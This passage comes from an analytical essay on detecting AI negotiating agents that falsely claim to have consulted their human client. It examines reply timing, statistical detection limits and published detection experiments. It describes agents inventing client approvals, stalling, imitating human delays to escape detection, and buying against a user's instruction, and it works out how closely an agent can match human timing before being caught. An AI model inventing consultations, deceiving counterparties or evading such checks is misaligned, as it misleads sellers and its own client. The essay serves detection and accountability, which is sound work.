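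The seller could instead ask something that only the client would know. If the client once came to inspect the machine, the seller can write, "Please ask your client which side the dent is on." An agent that asks nobody has to guess, refuse or make an excuse. Suppose it guesses among four sides and is right 25% of the time, while a client who saw the dent remembers correctly 90% of the time. A wrong answer is then 0.75 ÷ 0.10 = 7.5 times as likely if the agent asked nobody as if it asked the client, and a right answer is 0.25 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.28, times as likely.

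This test works even if the client is slow to notice messages. But it fails if the agent's files include the client's notes about the visit, because the agent could answer from them. The seller can learn little from a refusal, since a client may find the question odd. A right answer shows only that the client answered that question. Even if the seller asks about the dent and the price in one message, the agent could forward the first question and invent an answer to the second.

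### When the machine is doing the thinking

A hard question can slow down the agent as well as the client. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they tend to write more for harder problems. At an assumed 80 tokens a second, 400 tokens of reasoning about a delivery date take about 5 seconds, and 16,000 tokens about a price, a warranty and a loan take about 3 minutes 20 seconds. An agent that never contacts its client would then take over three minutes longer on the hard question, which is a third of the gap between agent A's easy and hard questions.

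The average computing times of the Gemini bargaining helpers show that models differ in speed, but not how much one model slows down as questions get harder. ChatGPT's web agent sometimes took far longer than usual on the same pages, so software's response time can vary by minutes even when the task stays the same. A gap of a few minutes between easy and hard questions is therefore poor evidence that the agent consulted a human. The gap would be better evidence if the seller knew which model it was dealing with and had timed that model on questions the model answers without claiming to consult anyone.

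The seller can also compare the delay on a question that is hard for the agent with the delay on one that is hard for the client. "Which of these twelve payment plans costs least, and will your client take it?" requires a lot of arithmetic from the agent, but the client only has to say yes or no. "Would your client rather have the warranty or $1,500 off?" requires no arithmetic, but the client may find it hard to choose. If the answer about payment plans takes longer, the agent's computing probably explains the delay. If the answer about the warranty takes longer, a person may be considering it. However, an agent that invents the client's preference may also reason at length about the warranty, because the choice is close for the model too.

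The size of the difference in delay is more useful evidence than its direction. In the laboratory, people's response times differed by seconds, which an agent's computing time would easily hide. On eBay, they differed by half an hour to more than two hours, far longer than a model should need to reason about a warranty. An hour's difference is therefore hard to explain by computing time alone, although a builder can create one by making the agent wait longer after hard questions.

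### A client who makes the other side wait

So far the client has answered as soon as they decided. But a client may decide in a minute and still want the seller to wait until tomorrow.

Economists have studied strategic delay since the 1980s. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Admati and Perry (1987) let bargainers choose how long to wait between offers, and found equilibria in which they wait to signal a strong position. The signal is credible because an eager buyer loses more by waiting. Suppose one buyer values a machine at $70,000 and another at $60,000, and a day's delay costs each of them a tenth of their gain from the deal. If the seller would take $58,500 today, or $58,000 from a buyer who waits until tomorrow, the first buyer gains more by buying today and the second gains more by waiting.

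| Client's value | Gain from buying today | Gain from waiting a day | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | $11,500 | 0.9 × $12,000 = $10,800 | Buy today |
| $60,000 | $1,500 | 0.9 × $2,000 = $1,800 | Wait |

Only a client with little to gain waits, so a seller who sees a client wait has reason to believe the client won't pay much more. In Admati and Perry's model, the delay doesn't disappear as the minimum time between offers shrinks, so it might persist even with agents that can reply within seconds.

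Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, extended the idea to bargainers who are unsure of each other's positions. Those who expect large gains concede earlier, and every worthwhile deal eventually happens, but only after costly delay. Other models suggest when a buyer is likely to delay strategically. Bac (2000), in *Signaling bargaining power*, finds that buyers of a durable good, such as a machine, signal strength by delay alone if they are patient enough. Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, finds that a buyer who places a low value on the good is less able to signal this by delaying if the seller can sell to someone else.

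Waiting may also be a bluff. In *Only Time Will Tell*, Starkov (2022) studies a general model in which nobody can commit to future behaviour. Under its assumptions, actions that hurt whoever takes them can reveal information only through a war of attrition, in which the weakest type sometimes gives in and sometimes holds out like the rest. A client who has held out for three days is more likely to be in a strong position than one who has held out for an hour, but the seller can't rule out that the client is eager and pretending not to be.

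In *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, Fong and Waisman (2025) studied the eBay data. Slow bargainers may differ from quick ones in other ways, so Fong and Waisman used each person's delay in the previous negotiation, with a different opponent, to isolate differences unrelated to the current item, such as how much time the person was spending online. When sellers took twice as long as average to make a counteroffer, the chance that the buyer would counter again fell by 6.3% and the chance of a sale fell by 4.4%. When buyers took twice as long, sellers were 5% more likely to accept and 3% more likely to decline. Stalling may therefore help a buyer a little, at some risk of losing the deal.

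People on eBay also seemed to allow for sleep, since delays of more than six hours had a smaller effect when the original offer had arrived between midnight and 5 am. Fong and Waisman say the results are consistent with delay being a signal of strength, but they can't tell whether anyone delayed on purpose.

A seller could thus read the same slow answer in two opposite ways. Cotet and colleagues found that eBay sellers who took longer to reject one offer were more likely to accept the next, which suggests that a slow rejection was a close decision. In the theory of strategic delay, a slow answer means that the other side has little to gain. Buyers seem to react more in line with the second reading, since Cotet and colleagues also found that they were less likely to make another offer after a slow rejection, though they may simply have lost interest.

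A client who was consulted may also be stalling, which can distort the comparison of easy and hard questions. For example, a client might settle on $58,000 within a minute but tell the agent to hold that answer until the next morning, while letting it pass on answers about delivery and paint at once. The seller would then get answers to easy questions in minutes and to price questions the next day, as if the client had agonised over the price. An agent with nobody to ask could delay its answers in the same way.

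## How well an agent can imitate human timing

Timing imitation means choosing delays that resemble a person's. If an agent holds back an answer until the next morning, the seller cannot tell from the delay whether the answer is real or invented. An agent that imitated human timing perfectly would look like an agent with a real client on every reply.

No timing test can detect perfect imitation. Suppose that, given everything the seller knows (the question, the hour, the client's earlier replies), an invented consultation produces each possible delay exactly as often as a real one. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for every delay. Multiplying the ratios for fifty delays still gives 1, so observing more delays doesn't help the seller tell real consultations from invented ones.

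### The smallest error any detector can make

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works out the same limit for programs that try to recognise AI-written text. The argument gives the detector every advantage. It knows exactly how often each source produces each observation, and the two sources are equally common. The best it can do is name the source that produces the observation more often. Its error rate is then

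smallest error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sources' probabilities. Suppose real clients answer within the hour 50% of the time, and agents that invent consultations do so 60% of the time. The differences are 0.1 for answers within the hour and 0.1 for later ones, so TV is 0.1 and the best possible detector is wrong 45% of the time. If the two sources match exactly, TV is 0 and the detector might as well toss a coin. It makes no errors only if TV is 1, which means that no delay can come from both sources. As Schnell points out, a cleverer detector can't remove the overlap, because the overlap comes from the observations themselves.

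The condition "given everything the seller knows" is demanding. An agent that draws its delays from a list of real reply times matches people overall, but it fails the condition if the seller compares easy questions with hard ones. But an agent can meet the condition without imitating anyone. If it forwards the seller's question about the dent to the client and invents an answer about the price, the false answer about the price arrives after a real person's delay.

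The seller has one advantage over someone checking a finished text, because the seller can test how the agent responds. Schnell contrasts such a text with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator can choose each question in light of earlier answers. A seller can likewise send an offer at an odd hour or ask something that only the client would know. To pass as consulting a client, the agent has to match a client's delays in each new case.

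### How small differences add up

Most imitations will be slightly wrong, so the seller needs to know how quickly a small error shows. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write *Q*(*t*) for the probability of a delay *t* if the agent invented the consultation, and *P*(*t*) for its probability if the consultation was real. Then

*D* = Σ *Q*(*t*) × ln(*Q*(*t*) ÷ *P*(*t*))

where the sum runs over all possible delays. In words, *D* is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the agent is inventing its consultations, or the evidence that each delay gives against the agent on average. It is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. If the delays are independent, their divergences add up.

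In the earlier example, a real client gave 5% of answers at night, and an agent that ignored the clock gave a third. The divergence is 0.333 × ln(0.333 ÷ 0.05) + 0.667 × ln(0.667 ÷ 0.95), or about 0.40 per answer. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the seller can expect a ratio of around 100 after a dozen answers.

Christian Cachin applied this measure to steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking data. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) dates his work to 1998. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin describe the standard setting, in which two prisoners may write to each other, but a warden reads everything and will stop them if he detects a hidden message. Cachin's strictest standard requires letters with a hidden message to have the same distribution as letters without one, so that the divergence is 0. No statistical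 test can then reliably detect the message.

The seller is in the warden's position. Wang and Moulin include the timing of data packets among the places where someone could hide information. But an agent has an easier task than the prisoners, who must alter their letters to carry a message, because its delays don't have to carry one and it therefore has no reason to distort them.

### What a negotiation can reveal

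Suppose the client's delays are log-normal with a median of 47 minutes, the Yahoo figure, and the agent's are log-normal with a median of 30. Let the standard deviation of the logarithms, σ, be 1.5 for both, which puts about two thirds of the client's answers between 10 minutes and three and a half hours. For two log-normal distributions with equal spread,

*D* = (ln(47 ÷ 30))² ÷ (2σ²) = 0.045 per delay

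The table shows the typical ratio and the error for a seller who knows both distributions. The typical ratio is the median among agents that invent a consultation. The error is for the case where invented and real consultations are equally common.

| Consultations | Typical likelihood ratio | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 44% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 37% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 25% |
| 103 | 100 | 6% |

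The seller would need about 103 consultations to expect a ratio of 100, but the sale of a used machine might involve only three. So an agent can get the client's median wrong by more than a third with little risk of exposure.

A spread of 1.5 may also be too favourable to the seller. A log-normal curve with σ of about 2.7 fits the Yahoo replies much better, and at that spread the seller would need about 330 consultations. But the Yahoo data pool more than a million pairs of people, and one client's delays probably vary less.

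Getting the spread wrong is a much worse mistake. If the agent's delays have the right median but a σ of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the divergence is 0.65 per delay, and about seven consultations are enough to give an expected ratio of 100.

These results assume log-normal delays, but a similar limit applies to any distribution. Pinsker's inequality, which *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) uses to argue that AI text will become undetectable, limits TV to at most the square root of *D* ÷ 2. For five delays with a total divergence of 0.22, TV is therefore at most 0.33, so even the best detector would be wrong at least a third of the time.

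A fixed difference between two sources eventually becomes detectable as samples accumulate. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues this for social media accounts that post many texts. If the samples are independent, the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources' sets of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow, however close the sources are. Steganography has a similar problem. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review, gives a square-root law, under which a sender with an imperfect disguise who sends *n* images must keep the total hidden content proportional to √*n* or almost certainly be caught. Four times as many images can therefore carry only twice as much hidden content.

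A single sale is too short to give the seller enough delays to analyze. A marketplace could pool the delays of many agents from one supplier, so that fifty buyers with two consultations each would supply a hundred delays. But people answer at different speeds, so the marketplace would have to know how fast each buyer usually answers.

The calculation also assumes that the seller knows the client's median is 47 minutes. A seller who doesn't know this can't distinguish an agent with a median of 30 minutes from one whose client is a little quicker than average. Schnell makes the equivalent point about writing, which has no single human distribution, so what matters is how close some plausible human comes to some plausible machine. An agent that consistently behaves like one believable client could go through a thousand consultations without giving a seller who has never met that client any evidence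 against it.

### What is easy to copy, and what is harder

A builder can make an agent wait a minimum time, vary its delays as a human would and keep office hours without knowing anything about the client. Tests based on these features therefore catch few agents except those whose builders haven't considered timing.

One principal's habits are harder to copy than those of people in general, and a seller can detect the difference even without having met the principal. Suppose half of all clients usually answer within the hour, half usually take longer, and each keeps to their habit 90% of the time. Suppose also that an agent draws each delay independently from the pooled delays of all clients. A single answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1, because agents and clients both answer within the hour half the time. With four answers, the seller can check whether the supposed client has a habit.

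| Four answers, sorted into under and over an hour | Likelihood ratio for invention |
|---|---|
| All four on the same side | 0.19 |
| Three on one side, one on the other | 1.7 |
| Two on each side | 7.7 |

A test like this finds nothing if the agent sticks to one habit per client, unless the seller already knows the real client's habit.

Delays that depend on the question are also harder to copy than delays that only have the right average, because the agent has to judge what this client would find difficult, though the seller has to guess at that too.

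A single answer given during an outage or a holiday can be strong evidence that the agent invented it. Suppose a storm cuts off phone and internet in the client's town from 14:00 to 16:00, and at 15:00 the agent writes that its client has just agreed to $58,000. If a real client could get an answer out in 1% of such cases, while an agent inventing the answer without knowing about the storm would answer in that window half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50 in favor of invention. A public holiday is weaker evidence, because many people still approve things on holiday.

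This works only if the seller knows something about the client's day that the agent doesn't, and the agent usually knows more. An agent with access to the client's calendar and email can see a dentist's appointment or a week in Tokyo, while the seller may not know which country the client lives in.

The hardest part of imitating human timing is probably keeping delays consistent across several counterparties. Suppose ten sellers each make the same buyer's agent an offer at noon, while the client is in a meeting until one o'clock. A real client would answer nobody for an hour, then several sellers in quick succession. If the agent instead drew ten separate delays with a median of 47 minutes and σ of 1.5, each would have a 44% chance of exceeding an hour, but all ten would do so only about once in 4,000 tries. A silence that affects every negotiation at once therefore suggests a common cause,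 such as a meeting or a fault in the agent's software.

Each of the ten sellers sees only its own wait, which looks ordinary in either case. To tell the difference, the sellers would have to compare their waits, or a marketplace that carries all ten negotiations would have to do it for them. Comparing the agent's statements would reveal even more. If it told one seller at 12:20 that it was on the phone with its client and another at 12:25 that nobody could reach the client until 1:00, at least one statement is probably false.

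### Experiments on imitation

There seem to be no experiments on agents that imitate the timing of a consultation. The closest studies are of agents that operate websites or phone apps, where a detector has far more data than a seller does.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser through Playwright, an automation tool, and compared them with recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs and with simulated bots. They then disguised the agent in four increasingly elaborate ways. The simplest used curved mouse paths and random pauses of half a second to two seconds, and the most elaborate replayed real people's mouse movements. Their detectors caught the agent in every session, including all 524 with replayed human movements.

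Timing had little to do with this result. Playwright doesn't produce the stream of small movement and scrolling signals that a physical mouse does, and replaying a human path doesn't restore them. Choudhary and colleagues had expected an agent's rhythm of pausing, thinking and acting to reveal it, and designed four measures of that rhythm. Their detector still caught every agent when they dropped all four. They also say that an agent whose input passes through the operating system would probably escape detection.

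Other browser studies rely on similar traces. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) distinguished seven browsing agents from people and from one another by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. The seller of the used machine receives only a finished message and its arrival time, so the perfect detection rate in the browser study gives no reason to expect detection to succeed in a text negotiation.

In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) conclude from a stress test of websites' defences that the timing between an agent's actions remained a usable signal.

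Timing matters more in *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026), although the paper addresses a different question. The researchers assumed that the visitor to a website was an agent and tried to tell which of 14 language models was driving it. Their classifier relied mainly on tempo, such as how long a model paused before acting and how much its pauses varied. When they added random delays between the agent's actions, the classifier did much worse. After they retrained it on sessions with such delays, it largely recovered, partly by giving more weight to what the agents did, such as where they clicked.

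A detector built for agents that don't disguise their timing may fail against ones that do, and it can recover only if it is retrained on examples of the disguise. A marketplace might collect those examples, but a person selling one machine can't. The experiment used random delays that weren't modelled on people, so it doesn't show how well a detector would recover against closer imitations of human timing.

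The classifier also needed a lot of data. Its average F1 score across the 14 models was 0.27 after ten events, 0.56 after fifty and 0.72 after a hundred. Guessing would score about 0.07. Choosing among 14 models is harder than choosing between two explanations, but most negotiations have fewer than ten events.

Agents using phone apps can be too slow to pass for human, which is the opposite of the buyer's agent's problem. *Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents using mobile apps. People usually tapped again almost at once, while one agent typically took 5 to 10 seconds between actions and another took 50 to 80, because their models were computing. To hide these gaps, the researchers had the agents make small, pointless movements while they waited.

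The table compares runs with and without these fake actions. In all the runs, the agents also used copied human swipes and longer taps. The detector in the table uses only the gaps between actions. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Type of app | Detector's accuracy, without → with fake actions | Tasks completed, without → with fake actions |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 88% → 60% | 56% → 45% |
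| Shopping | 90% → 57% | 71% → 60% |
| Video | 91% → 56% | 84% → 75% |
| Trip planning | 80% → 50% | 71% → 15% |
| Office and learning | 88% → 56% | 52% → 29% |

The fake actions made the gaps look nearly human but interfered with the work, most of all in trip planning. The agent doesn't know what its fake taps have changed on the screen, so its original plan can fail. The abstract says that agents can imitate people well "without sacrificing performance", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The completion rates look noisy, however. On social media, changing only the shape of the swipes raised completion from 48% to 67%, although a more natural swipe shouldn't make an agent better at its task.

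Even when the agents used fake movements to hide the gaps, a classifier that looked at their swipes still identified them more than 99% of the time, and the repetitive fake movements made some features easier to spot. A text negotiation has no swipes, and an agent that answers too fast can slow down by waiting instead of adding fake actions. Waiting can't break its plan.

Researchers have also slowed down software in conversations and surveys. In their Turing tests, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen delayed the models' messages, with longer waits for longer messages, so that instant replies wouldn't expose them. Sean Westwood's 2025 synthetic survey respondent took a plausible time to read each question and typed its answers one key at a time. The models fooled people and the synthetic respondent passed quality checks, but the text of their answers contributed too, so neither result shows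 how much the delays helped. Both systems also imitated only one person reading and typing, which takes seconds or minutes, while a consultation can include hours of waiting for someone else who is eating, sleeping or doing other work.

Zhu and colleagues expect phone platforms to detect agents by checking whether behaviour matches a particular user's history rather than that of people in general, and expect agents to respond by learning their own user's habits. Negotiating agents may well learn to imitate their clients' reply times too, since the companies that host them already have the real times in their logs.

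### Whether waiting costs too much

One could object that an agent can imitate a slow human only by waiting as long as the human would. It can invent an approval in a second, but it must delay its reply by an hour if the seller is to see an hour's delay. If time matters to the buyer, having to wait might discourage the agent from inventing consultations.

With a median delay of 47 minutes and σ of 1.5, the average delay is about 145 minutes, because a few waits are very long. Three invented consultations would add a little over seven hours. If a client would gain $11,500 by buying today, and a day's wait costs a tenth of the gain, as in the earlier example of strategic delay, then seven hours cost about $360. If the invented limit brings the price down from $62,000 to $58,000, the client saves $4,000, far more than the wait costs.

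A rival buyer can change this. The table gives the expected loss from the same seven hours if someone else might buy the machine in the meantime.

| Chance per hour that a rival buys the machine | Chance of losing it in seven hours | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | about $1,600 |
| 10% | 53% | about $6,100 |

If the risk of losing the machine is 2% an hour, the bluff is still worthwhile if it saves $4,000. At 10% it isn't, and an agent that wants the machine would do better to answer quickly without claiming to have consulted a human. The risk of waiting can therefore deter bluffing by agents that need a quick deal in a busy market.

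But the risk of losing a deal to a rival during the wait also deters honest agents, who face the same risk when they really ask their clients. When that risk is high, both real and faked consultations become rarer, so a seller who sees a long delay can't conclude that it was more likely to be real. A burden separates honest agents from dishonest ones only if it is heavier for the dishonest ones. Here it may be lighter for them, because they don't have to interrupt a client and can choose when the wait ends.

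The seller might instead say that its price holds for only ten minutes. An agent that keeps to its imitated delays would meet that deadline only about 15% of the time, so one that wants the deal has to answer faster than usual. If it always meets the deadline and a real client would do so 15% of the time, an answer within ten minutes gives a likelihood ratio of about 6.6 in favor of imitation. But real clients who know about the deadline will hurry, and if they meet it 60% of the time, the ratio is only 1.7.

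An agent that is stalling loses nothing by waiting, because delay is its aim. If the buyer wants the seller to spend a night worrying that the deal will collapse, the agent can give a respectable reason for the delay by saying "My client is still thinking about it." Going by the eBay data, such a delay may even help the buyer a little.

Software is also better at stalling than people are. A human negotiator who spends the day waiting can't do much else, but an agent can wait in a hundred negotiations at once using almost no computing power. The seller could put pressure on a stalling agent by raising its price by $200 for every hour without an answer, but this would charge a client who is stuck in a meeting just as much.

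## How much weight a suspicious delay can bear

Suppose a timing test flags 80% of invented consultations and 5% of real ones, so that a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. The odds that a flagged agent asked nobody depend on both this ratio and the base rate, which here means the share of all claimed consultations that agents invent. A seller therefore can't conclude from the flag alone that the odds are 16 to 1.

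If agents invent 100 of every 1,000 consultations they claim, the test flags 80 of the invented ones and 45 of the 900 real ones, so a flagged consultation has a 64% chance (80 ÷ 125) of being invented. If agents invent only 10 of every 1,000, the test flags 8 invented consultations and about 50 real ones, and the chance falls to 14%.

A flag is also weaker evidence when agents imitate human delays. If they do this well enough that the test catches only 10% of invented consultations, it will still flag 5% of honest clients. The table gives the chance that a flagged consultation was invented.

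| Share of claimed consultations that agents invent | Test catches 80% | Test catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 67% |
| 10% | 64% | 18% |
| 1% | 14% | 2% |

The seller can't look up which row applies, because nobody seems to have measured how often agents invent consultations.

A clean result also becomes less reassuring as the test catches fewer inventions. If 10% of claimed consultations are invented and the test catches 80% of those, an unflagged consultation has a 2.3% chance of being invented. If the test catches only 10% of them, that chance is 9.5%, barely below the original 10%.

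### Two signs with one cause

An agent may show more than one sign. Suppose that very regular delays appear in 40% of agents that invent consultations and 5% of agents that really ask, and that the same percentages hold for answers in the middle of the night. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio of 8. If the two signs are independent within each group of agents, an agent that shows both has a combined ratio of 8 × 8 = 64.

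Multiplying is valid only if, among inventing agents and among honest ones separately, those that show one sign are no more likely to show the other. A plain timer breaks this condition because it produces both regular delays and answers at 3 am. The table shows how much this matters with a base rate of 10%.

| How the two signs occur | Ratio for both together | Chance of invention |
|---|---|---|
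| Independently in both groups | 64 | 88% |
| Always together in inventing agents, independently in honest ones | 160 | 95% |
| Always together in both groups | 8 | 47% |

In the second row, the pair is stronger evidence than multiplication suggests, because the timer causes both signs and few honest clients would show both by coincidence. The third row applies if honest clients also have a common cause for the two signs. For example, a company might have approvers in London, Singapore and San Francisco, and software that releases their answers every half-hour. It would show regular timing and night answers together, so the second sign would add nothing to the first.

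A seller rarely knows enough about honest clients to choose between these rows, so the cautious choice is to count two signs as one whenever a single innocent arrangement could produce both.

### Looking until something turns up

The more signs a seller checks, the more likely a real client is to be wrongly flagged by at least one. If each sign wrongly flags 5% of real clients and the signs are independent, five signs flag 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of them and twenty flag 64%. A suspicious seller reading an afternoon's messages can easily try twenty, such as whether two delays match to the minute, whether every refusal comes faster than every acceptance, or whether no answer ever arrives at a quarter past.

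Suppose 10% of claimed consultations are invented, and the seller catches 90% of these instead of 80% by treating an agent as suspect if any of five signs appears. The chance that a flagged consultation is an invention then falls from 64% to 31%, because the extra signs flag far more honest clients than bluffing agents.

The seller can avoid this by choosing the signs and thresholds before looking at the record. With twenty signs, keeping false alarms near 5% overall requires setting each threshold so that only 0.25% of real clients would cross it. Someone who notices an oddity afterwards can treat it as a guess and test it on later replies.

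### Whom a timing test flags by mistake

Most innocent causes of odd timing are lasting habits or arrangements. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will therefore probably flag mostly the same one in twenty honest clients each time, rather than spreading its false alarms evenly across all of them.

This limits what a repeat test can do. In the example with 100 inventions in 1,000 claims, suppose the seller tests every agent twice. If the errors are independent, the test flags 64 of the inventing agents both times but only about 2 of the honest ones, so an agent flagged twice has a 97% chance of having invented its claim. If the second test flags the same 80 inventing agents and the same 45 honest ones, the chance stays at 64%.

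People who decide quickly are one group whose real consultations a timing rule could flag. In the eBay data that Fong and Waisman studied, a rule that flagged any response made within a minute of the other side's offer would have caught 2.6% of sellers' counteroffers and 2.4% of buyers'. A ten-minute rule would have caught about 20%. Consulting someone through an agent should take slightly longer than responding directly.

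An approval that arrives while the client is on a plane or cut off by a storm looks invented, but the client's assistant may have given it from somewhere else.

A test that flags answers given at night will flag people in other time zones if the seller guesses their location wrongly, and a test that flags regular timing will flag every deal made by firms that batch approvals. A marketplace that automatically suspended flagged agents would therefore keep excluding the same honest firms.

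### How people read a delay

Most counterparties will judge a delay by impression rather than calculation, and those impressions don't track whether anyone was consulted. In fourteen experiments with 7,565 participants, Ziano and Wang (2020) found in *Slow Lies* that people judged slower answers less sincere, in settings from everyday conversation to police interrogation. Participants seemed to assume that a slow speaker was suppressing the truth and making something up.

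A seller who treats a slow answer as a sign of insincerity would misjudge the claim "I've just checked with my client". An agent that says this after three seconds would sound more sincere than one that takes twenty minutes, although the fast claim is almost certainly false. The experiments don't transfer directly, since one of them used pauses of up to ten seconds and the listener had no reason to think the speaker was asking someone else. Ziano and Wang also found that a delay reduced perceived sincerity less when listeners could attribute it to mental effort, so "let me ask my client" may excuse a wait that would otherwise seem dishonest. Telling people to ignore response speed reduced its influence on their judgements.

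Other studies found that people read a delay as hesitation. *Decision time as information in judgment and choice* (Van de Calseyde, Keren and Zeelenberg, 2014) found that observers took decision time as a sign of how much doubt a person had felt, and that this affected whom they wanted to negotiate with. *Effect of Response Time on Perceptions of Bargaining Outcomes* (Srivastava and Oza, 2006) found that bargainers were happier with a deal when the other side accepted their offer after a delay rather than at once, because they inferred that the opponent had been torn. An agent could exploit this by waiting an hour to accept an offer so that the seller feels it bargained well.

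*The effects of observed decision time on expectations of extremity and cooperation*, by Evans and van de Calseyde, reports four studies of games in which people contribute to a common pool. Participants expected fast deciders to be either very selfish or very cooperative, and thought them less moral than slow ones.

But a slow reply can also look immoral, depending on the offer. Teichmann (2025), in *The Effect of Response Timing in Negotiations*, had 213 people play sellers who received a counteroffer either early or a few minutes later. Buyers who made a low counteroffer late seemed much less moral and less eager to reach a deal, while those who made a generous one late seemed more eager. Timing alone didn't change the prices sellers expected. A seller might therefore react differently to the buyer's agent, which returned after twenty minutes with $58,000 against $62,000, than to one that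 took just as long to offer $61,500.

Pausing can also increase sales, which gives an agent a reason to invent a consultation. *When Waiting Pays*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes experiments by Preyas Desai and Pranav Jindal in which people could buy mugs, tumblers and USB drives. In one, 64% bought at a fixed price and 87% bought when they could bargain and the seller paused unexpectedly, for instance to take a phone call. Bargaining without a pause gave results similar to fixed prices, so the pause seems to have caused most of the increase. Desai suggests that people who wait longer than planned may conclude that they really want the product. The effect disappeared when buyers knew about the delay in advance.

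These experiments suggest that a counterparty's suspicion about a delay deserves little weight until the counterparty has compared the delay with how long clients usually take to reply. However, none of the experiments asked participants to tell real consultations from invented ones.

### How AI agents read a delay

The seller might leave this judgement to its own AI agent. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a related problem, in which AI hacking agents had to decide whether a website was genuine. Language models simulated 16 web applications, and the hacking agents knew that a site might be a decoy and could report it and leave.

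The five models that played the applications had median response times of 3.3 to 13.7 seconds. In their logs, the attackers repeatedly cited slow responses and timeouts as evidence of a fake. Yet Vero and colleagues found no clear correlation between a decoy's speed and how often the attackers detected it, though five models are too few to rule out a modest effect. The attackers also commonly cited inconsistent answers, which may have mattered more.

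A further test against one attacker, Google's Gemini CLI, supports the same conclusion. The table shows three versions of the decoy and, in the last column, the share of functional tests each passed, a measure of how faithfully it imitated the real application.

| Decoy | Median response time | Detected as fake | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 s | 38% | 97% |
| DiffusionGemma | 0.6 s | 50% | 89% |
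| DiffusionGemma with stored answers | 0.2 s | 79% | 81% |

The attacker detected the faster decoys more often, probably because their answers were worse. In the main experiment, Gemini CLI also flagged genuine applications about as readily as decoys, so Vero and colleagues call its judgements unreliable.

These agents timed a server's responses rather than a client's, so the detection rates don't apply to negotiation, though the mismatch between stated reasons and results probably does. If the seller's agent reports that a nineteen-minute gap "indicates a simulated pause", the seller should ask how often it reports the same thing about clients who really answered.

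### What each party can check

A marketplace that carries the agent's messages to its client can check its log instead of inferring a consultation from delays. If the log contains a question and an answer between the offer and the reply, it hardly matters how often agents invent consultations.

| Who is checking | What they have | What timing can do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Arrival times of the agent's messages | Expose replies too fast for a person; suggest when to ask for confirmation |
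| Marketplace | Times of the question and the client's answer; records of many agents | Check the order of events; choose which cases to examine first |
| Client | The questions that reached them and when they answered | Expose a false claim, if the agent or marketplace shows them what it told the seller |

A timing test mainly helps the marketplace decide which logs to open first. A false alarm wastes only a few minutes of someone's time, as long as the marketplace examines the log before penalising anyone.

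Even a log can lead to a false accusation. Zhao and Li list unlogged human corrections, such as a manager correcting the agent offline, among the common failures in systems like theirs. If the buyer phones the person who runs the agent and says "58, no more", the log will contain no question or answer, even though a real consultation took place.

The records may also belong to different companies. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it to find one but not buy it. The agent's provider has the instruction, the shop has the order and the payment service has the charge. All three records can be accurate without connecting the purchase to the instruction. Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that every company involved would store, so that investigators could match the records.

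American rules may eventually cover part of this. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. According to Luitel, it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, has drafted a plan for work on agents' identity and permissions, but its first stage covers only agents inside organisations and leaves out those from untrusted outside sources, such as the one the seller is dealing with.

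### What a flag justifies

How sure the seller needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Suppose calling a bluff would raise the price from $58,000 to $60,000, but accusing an honest client would end the talks and cost the seller $3,000. The accusation pays on average only if the chance of a bluff is above 3,000 ÷ (2,000 + 3,000) = 60%. At 64% the seller gains about $200 on average, and at 14% it loses about $2,300. A request for confirmation costs almost nothing, so the seller can make one at 14%, or even with no flag.

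Estate agents in the United States have a rule for such requests. Under the National Association of Realtors' *2024 Code of Ethics & Standards of Practice*, a broker who submits an offer can ask the seller's broker to confirm in writing that it went to the seller. If the seller has waived the right to see offers, the seller's broker must say so instead, much as an AI agent might disclose standing authority. *What's New in NAR's 2026 Code of Ethics & Standards of Practice*, from the local association GAAR, shows the same wording in the current code. Because the rule makes the request routine, asking needn't imply that anyone has lied.

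A human broker who gives a false affirmation breaks the association's code, but an AI agent can give one as easily as it made the original claim. The seller therefore needs an answer from the client through a channel the agent can't write to, such as the email address the client used when they first discussed the machine. Sending this request to every buyer above a certain price also avoids singling out clients who decide quickly or are abroad.

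If the seller objects to the wait itself, an agreed reply window may be enough. The seller could write that $62,000 stands until noon tomorrow, that it doesn't expect an answer sooner, and that it will keep showing the machine to other buyers in the meantime. The wait then does the seller little harm, and a client who is in a meeting isn't penalized for a slow answer, as they would be under a charge of $200 an hour. Desai and Jindal's results suggest that a delay also influences the other side less when they expect it.

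A deadline for the agent's reply has to give honest clients enough time to respond. Fong and Waisman found that among eBay users who made a counteroffer, 85% of sellers and 80% of buyers did so within 12 hours. A 12-hour limit would have cut off the rest. A deadline addresses stalling but doesn't show whether the agent's claim is true, because an agent can invent a consultation within any time limit.

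### What a signed approval proves

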